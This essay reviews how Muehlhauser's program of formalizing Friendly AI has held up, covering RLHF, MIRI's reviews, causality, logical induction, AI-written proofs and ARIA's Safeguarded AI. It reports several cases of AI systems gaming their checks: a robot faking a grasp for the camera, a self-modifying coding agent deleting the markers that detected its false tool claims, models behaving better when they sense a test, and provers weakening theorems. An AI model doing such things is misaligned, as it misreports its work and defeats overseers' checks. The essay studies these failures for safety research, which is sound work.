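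Seven months later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave an answer to Steinhardt's question about how people's judgments could change an AI's goals. Amodei was one of the authors. A person watches two video clips of the AI's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores of clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the model's probability that the person will prefer A is

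P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the AI to do whatever the reward model scores highly. People then compare clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgments. Nobody had to define a good backflip for the robot, because people could recognise one. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the judgments took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward backflips directly, which worked but produced a less elegant backflip.

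The method does have a formal basis, because its formula for the probabilities is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. But that model describes how people choose between two things and leaves out what they value and why.

The method also failed in a way that Yudkowsky might have predicted. Another simulated robot was supposed to pick up an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. As in the smiling faces example, though on a smaller scale, the robot had learned to satisfy the test without doing the task. The researchers discovered the problem by experiment and fixed it easily, with no theory of deception, by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. They could do that because they could tell that the robot wasn't holding anything. People may not be able to spot such a failure when they judge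 the work of an AI more capable than they are.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell and had Karnofsky as its executive director, tried to judge the quality of MIRI's mathematics. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months, giving some preference to work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. All five belonged to highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the core of MIRI's theoretical programme. Two of four technical advisors and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the first four papers. The eight academics were seven professors of computer science and a graduate student. The fifth result, on logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and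 everyone except the outside academics met for a day to discuss their findings.

The four advisors were Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Olah, who all co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were well qualified, but they had already chosen a different approach from MIRI's. Christiano, who knew MIRI's work best, tended to be the most optimistic about it.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress". Its internal and external reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and in total about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had written software that lets a theorem-proving program reason, within limits, about proofs in its own logic. The paper's external reviewer thought few computer scientists could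 have done this.

The advisors mostly did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall judgment of the work's relevance "particularly tentative".

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had much more time to discuss it. For "Inductive Coherence", the best-known of the papers, Soares gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would be indifferent, and 20% each to good and bad reviews. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which impressed its reviewer most, a 10% chance of a good review.

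If MIRI was right about this, the bad reviews were only weak evidence against its work. Donors still had to decide whether to fund it, and the reviews gave them no reason to think it was good. MIRI (2016) replied that two of the papers reviewers disliked had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more important than those papers.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares 2016) shows a narrower disagreement than there seemed to be in 2013. Soares agreed with a reviewer that MIRI probably would not be able to prove strong claims about real AI systems. He also agreed that people were unlikely, by default, to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI reasons. But compared with the advisors, he thought it would be harder to align such an AI without this understanding, and easier for basic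 research to change what kind of AI came first. These two disagreements are not about mathematics, and reviewing five papers could not settle them.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant partly because it was unsure of its assessment, and partly because MIRI had been one of the first groups to explain the alignment problem and approached it differently from everyone else.

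### Dewey's estimates

In 2017, Dewey said he agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying. But he knew of no case where someone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system, one that derives how the system should reason from a few basic principles, to design a real system or fix a problem with one. He thought Solomonoff induction and AIXI were the closest things to finished HRAD research, and engineers did not seem to have got much out of them. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for more than inspiration. He was also struck by how few AI researchers supported HRAD.

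For these reasons, Dewey put the chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming that HRAD reached a high level of maturity and that researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for the other work, because he expected that training AI to reason in ways people approve of would leave little for HRAD to add. Neither number includes the chance that HRAD will fail to mature. If that chance were one half, for example, the 10% would become 5%.

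Dewey's optimism about learning from people relied on Christiano's argument that an AI does not need a perfect model of human values to know that its users do not want it to kill them. If its model is even roughly right, Christiano argued, it will ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, which will let them correct its remaining mistakes. Muehlhauser had worried in 2013 that a nearly Friendly AI might be worse than one that did not care about people at all, but Christiano expected most near misses to end well. Dewey admitted that there had been very little research on whether this was true, and he still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size.

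Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test. It had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible actions. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory, and he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to help designers as probability theory does now. He also said an AGI could be worth running even if nobody had proved it safe and its code still had bugs. That position is much less demanding than Muehlhauser's 2013 claim that an unproved Friendly AI would definitely fail.

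Soares worried about small mistakes early in the design that would be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that run past the end have been a major source of security flaws ever since. This shows that an early choice can do lasting harm, but C's designers did not lack a theory, since other languages already stored the length.

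Soares's answer also does not rebut Dewey's main point. Probability theory has helped AI designers, but nobody had derived a working AI system from a complete theory of rational agency, and Soares did not name one.

Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a larger grant, of $3.75 million over three years, for two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. Most of its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the size of the first but less than the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had turned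 down in 2016.

### The argument about the post

adamShimi, who wanted more theoretical work, criticized Muehlhauser's post by name in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). He divides the field into conceptual research, which tries to understand the problem and find possible solutions, and applied research, which tests ideas by experiment and adapts existing machine learning. He thought both were necessary and that conceptual research was being neglected.

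In an appendix, he rejects Muehlhauser's sequence as a description of the field. He says most researchers have given up hope of "formalizing all of philosophy" and then implementing the result. He argues that the sequence also reduces applied research to implementing theory, when experiments also produce insights. He thinks the important part of conceptual research is becoming less confused, which people can often do without formalizing anything.

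Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that Muehlhauser was claiming only that research on Friendly AI starts with vague ideas and tries to make them more formal. Bensinger said Muehlhauser was not proposing to turn all of philosophy into mathematics. He added that Pearl's work on causality was itself a case of becoming less confused.

adamShimi admitted to exaggerating, but said that MIRI's work in general had led people to think that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment at all. He had once believed this himself, and so had people he mentored. He blamed the emphasis on turning philosophy into mathematics, and said of less formal thinking, "that's how we have most of the big insights and arguments in the field." He also pointed out that Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had recently questioned some of Pearl's assumptions, so even the post's best example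 might not be the last word on causality.

Bensinger conceded that MIRI had done "a terrible job" of explaining its purpose. Its researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AGI and had immediately run into basic puzzles, such as how an agent should reason about itself. They worked on these puzzles to get them out of the way. But he still thought that both prosaic alignment and writing down a perfectly aligned AGI from scratch were "super doomed".

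Bensinger was right about what Muehlhauser wrote, but adamShimi was mostly complaining about how people took it. A few people's experience is some evidence for that complaint. In 2014, a MIRI staff member also cited the post to explain why MIRI valued mathematical skill, which is further evidence. Yudkowsky might have agreed with part of the complaint. In an email that Soares published with his comments on the 2016 reviews, Yudkowsky wrote that much of the benefit of safety research comes from getting people past obviously dangerous ideas, "which is not complex-math-dependent".

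The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar division in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment, formal methods, or both. He would have AI do a huge amount of this work, then use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Like Muehlhauser, he thinks mistakes are hardest to catch in the informal part of the subject, but he sees this as a reason to automate that part last.

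## How the sequence has held up

### Causality

Causality was the only one of Muehlhauser's examples that had reached everyday software by 2013, and it is still the strongest. A small example shows how much Pearl's mathematics can get out of data alone. Let X and Y be fair coins that land on 0 or 1, and let Z be 1 if either coin is 1. Knowing Y doesn't change the odds for X. If you learn that Z = 1, the pair (X, Y) is equally likely to be (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1), so the chance that X = 1 is 2/3. If you then learn that Y = 1, only (0,1) and (1,1) remain, and the chance falls to 1/2.

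So X and Y, like the flat battery and the empty tank, are independent until you know Z and dependent afterwards, and this pattern shows that both cause Z. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, then X and Y are dependent until you know Z and independent afterwards. The same is true if Z causes both X and Y, so this kind of data cannot distinguish a chain from a common cause.

The inference needs several assumptions. The variables must have no hidden common cause, and no variable can cause itself by way of its own effects. Once you know a variable's direct causes, you can learn more about it only from its effects. No independence can be a coincidence, which is called faithfulness. Fair coins can violate this last assumption. If X and Y are two fair coin flips, and Z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, then any two of the three variables are independent and any two determine the third, so the data look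 the same whichever variable is the effect.

Causal discovery is harder with real data. Chevalley and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, tested causal discovery methods on more than 200,000 measurements of cells in which experimenters had reduced the activity of particular genes. In theory such experiments should help a lot, because they can show which way causation runs when observation alone can't. But existing methods that used the experimental information did no better than methods that ignored it, although they had done better on simulated data. Many of the methods also performed poorly with so many genes. Nobody doubts Pearl's theorems, but some thirty years later engineers still can't rely on software to find the right causes in data like these. Epidemiologists often use his work differently, drawing the causal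 diagram themselves from what they already know and using his rules to calculate the size of an effect.

Pearl takes the list of variables as given. Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) also considers variables that can be defined from the ones on the list. Suppose X and Y are both 0 in 1% of cases and both 1 in 9%, while X = 0 and Y = 1 in 9%, and X = 1 and Y = 0 in the other 81%. X and Y are dependent, and Pearl's method cannot tell which comes first from two dependent variables alone. Garrabrant's method can also use a variable Z, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they match. Z is 1 in 90% of cases whatever X is, so it is independent of X, though not of Y. Garrabrant infers that X comes before Y, because Y looks as if it was computed from X and Z.

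His theory represents the possible worlds as a set with several independent factors. Together, the factors pick out one world, just as a row and a column pick out one square of a chessboard. The history of a variable is the smallest collection of factors that determines it, and X comes before Y if X's history is part of Y's. The theory still has to assume that independences are not coincidences, and it has led to nothing like the software built on Pearl's work.

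Even the post's best example, Pearl's mathematics, left out the question of where the variables come from. That supports Muehlhauser's warning that formalization tends to be incomplete. But Pearl's mathematics was still useful, which shows that an incomplete formalization can be good enough for many purposes.

### Programs that cooperate

The post mentions superrationality only briefly, but work on the idea has continued. One result uses Löb's theorem to show that two programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will, and to betray otherwise. Both proof searches succeed, even though the reasoning looks circular.

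The programs can cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also obstructed MIRI's self-modifying agents. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The formal system can prove this itself, since it has the code of both programs. It can therefore prove P, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. If the opponent always betrays, a consistent system cannot prove that it will cooperate, so the program betrays too.

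The original argument put no limit on how long the programs could search for a proof. Andrew Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, proved a version for programs that give up after a fixed but sufficiently long search. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses no proofs. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain then copies that move.

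In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played this kind of game by writing programs that could read each other's code. Some of the programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. This is more engineering than existed in 2013, but the proofs apply only to the short programs that the models write, and nobody can derive a proof of cooperation from the billions of parameters in a language model.

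### Solomonoff induction and self-modification

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps in Solomonoff's theory. His predictor needed unlimited computing power, so the theory didn't describe a reasoner that has not yet worked out the consequences of what it knows. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, describes such a reasoner by treating probabilities as prices in a market. A claim about a distant digit of π is like a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the digits have no pattern that such a trader could exploit, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near ten cents long before anyone calculates the digit. The algorithm can also assign sensible probabilities to claims about its own later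 probabilities. An ordinary computer could run it, but far too slowly to be useful.

The other gap was that the predictor could not represent a world that contained it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) studies agents that predict both their own actions and their observations. In the ideal version, which starts from Solomonoff's weighting of hypotheses, such agents can make consistent predictions about one another. They can also cooperate where ordinary agents would not, because each can reason about others that run a similar algorithm. This is close to Hofstadter's idea, though the paper reaches it differently. It closes the gap only in theory, since nobody can run the ideal agents.

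Researchers have done some engineering as well. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs to bring the networks closer to Solomonoff's ideal, and larger networks did better.

The self-modification results have the weakest record. Neither of the toy versions that Muehlhauser cited seems to have been used in a real system, and existing self-modifying systems rely on tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, though not the language model it runs on. Zhang and colleagues named it after a machine proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so the researchers tested each new version on programming tasks instead. The agent's score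 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent for making fewer false claims about having used its tools. One version of the agent removed the markers they were using to detect those claims, which they discovered by inspecting what it had done. MIRI had been right to worry that a machine that rewrites itself might satisfy the test without doing the task, but MIRI's mathematics of self-modification did nothing to prevent this.

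### Engineering without the theory

Developers built today's leading AI systems with deep learning and train them partly with human feedback, without waiting for a theory of how an ideal agent should reason. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, one participant had already guessed that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower algorithms, very different from what a designer who cared about safety would build from the ground up. So the success of deep learning counts against MIRI only if deep learning's methods have also made AI safe enough.

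The evidence on whether the sequence has held up is mixed. Training with human feedback has made language models much better at following instructions and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers did not need a theory of agency to achieve this.

But AI systems still sometimes find ways to score well without doing what their developers wanted, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers. Many people worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so more capable models will be better at gaming the grading.

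It is also hard to know how far to trust good test results, because language models sometimes generate remarks that they seem to be in a test, and they may behave better when they detect signs of one. Yudkowsky's objection to statistical testing is much stronger if the AI can distinguish test conditions from real ones.

Paul Christiano, a leading advocate of prosaic alignment, has warned that AI could take over. He argued that researchers should work on making existing methods safe, not that those methods were already safe.

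Safety work on existing methods has clearly been useful, and it did not have to wait for MIRI's mathematics. We still don't know whether such work is enough for AI far more capable than people. Muehlhauser's claim that a Friendly AI would definitely fail without a proof was about AI of that kind, so nobody has tested the claim. The failures of current methods also don't show that MIRI's mathematics would have done better, because nobody has used it to align a comparable system.

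### AI-written proofs

One of the main objections to MIRI's programme was lack of time, and AI has changed how long mathematics takes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic uses Claude to formalize proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude turned Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof into a form a computer can check. In November Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines long. Six checking programs have accepted it, but nobody can explain why it works, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

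Whether anyone understands a proof matters for MIRI's later account of its purpose. A proof that nobody understands will do if researchers need a theorem to build something, but it may not help them much if they are trying to become less confused about agency.

AI has also made it far easier to prove things about software. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input below a certain size would cause a crash. Claude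 also found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and that they apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

Anthropic and Theorem did not have to solve a philosophical problem first, because everyone agrees that a library should not crash. But a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers, and ruling those out requires someone to define which answers are right.

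Several people who work on verification argue that this is now the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs get easier to produce, "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling, and choosing the right abstractions". They work for a company that sells verification, which gives them an interest in the claim, but their examples are good. In one, researchers gave an AI the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" to formalize. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI's version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

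Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the originals only 60.5% of the time. Novaknown reports that in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI had published with its AI-written papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) describes a similar problem outside AI, a wrong specification in a formally verified cryptography library. Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with the library's developer, Cryspen, but Cryspen's Bhargavan agrees in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that developers need to be precise about what their proofs cover and assume.

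David Dalrymple, who designed a British programme of mathematical safety research, was more hopeful about one part of this. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says that a proof checker will be much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because the AI must prove its code correct in every case. Tolmach and Klaus in effect reply that an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. Both are right, because a checker is very hard to fool about whether a proof is valid but does not test whether the statement is the right one. The protection therefore depends on who chooses the statement and whether anybody reviews it.

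None of these writers discusses Muehlhauser's post, and they mostly write about ordinary software. It is therefore an inference, though a natural one, that if AI writes the proofs, the step from philosophy to mathematics remains the main difficulty in his sequence too. If anything, that step should be harder for Friendly AI, because engineers can compare a compression program's specification with a published standard, and no such standard exists for benevolence. AI might also help people write and criticize definitions, which would speed up this step too, but people would still have to judge whether a definition captured what they meant.

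### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, is an example of how this kind of research is adapting. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, and has a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to ensure that powerful AI does what people intend. For example, an AI would produce a controller for an electricity grid and a proof that the controller met a safety specification within a model of the grid. A small, trusted program would check the proof. The programme's aim was to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this sort.

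The speed of AI progress changed the plan twice. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialized AI to write the models and proofs, because Dalrymple now expected general-purpose AI to soon be able to do much of this. It moved the £18 million for that work into software tools. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems such as grids and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available. Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who became technical advisor.

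In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. She also expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and is funding research on how people can write and audit them. But she sees difficulties beyond definitions. It may be impractical to find an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, so the programme is also working on certificates, mathematical objects that an AI can learn to produce and a simple program can check.

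In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from its Mathematics for Safe AI research area into a broader one, Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to Dalrymple's page on the original area, the change affected no active funding and the area's remit continues in full. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical projects as still active, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents, and others as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on a mathematical theory of learning and AI safety. The cybersecurity call was still open in the autumn, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a verified product, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

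One of Ammann's examples of a safety specification is a limit on how much more likely an AI can make a harmful outcome than it would be if the AI did nothing. Pearl formalized this kind of counterfactual comparison. Muehlhauser left open which piece of the Friendly AI puzzle causal analysis was, and this example suggests a possible answer. Pearl's mathematics can help compare the two cases, but somebody still has to specify which outcomes are harmful.
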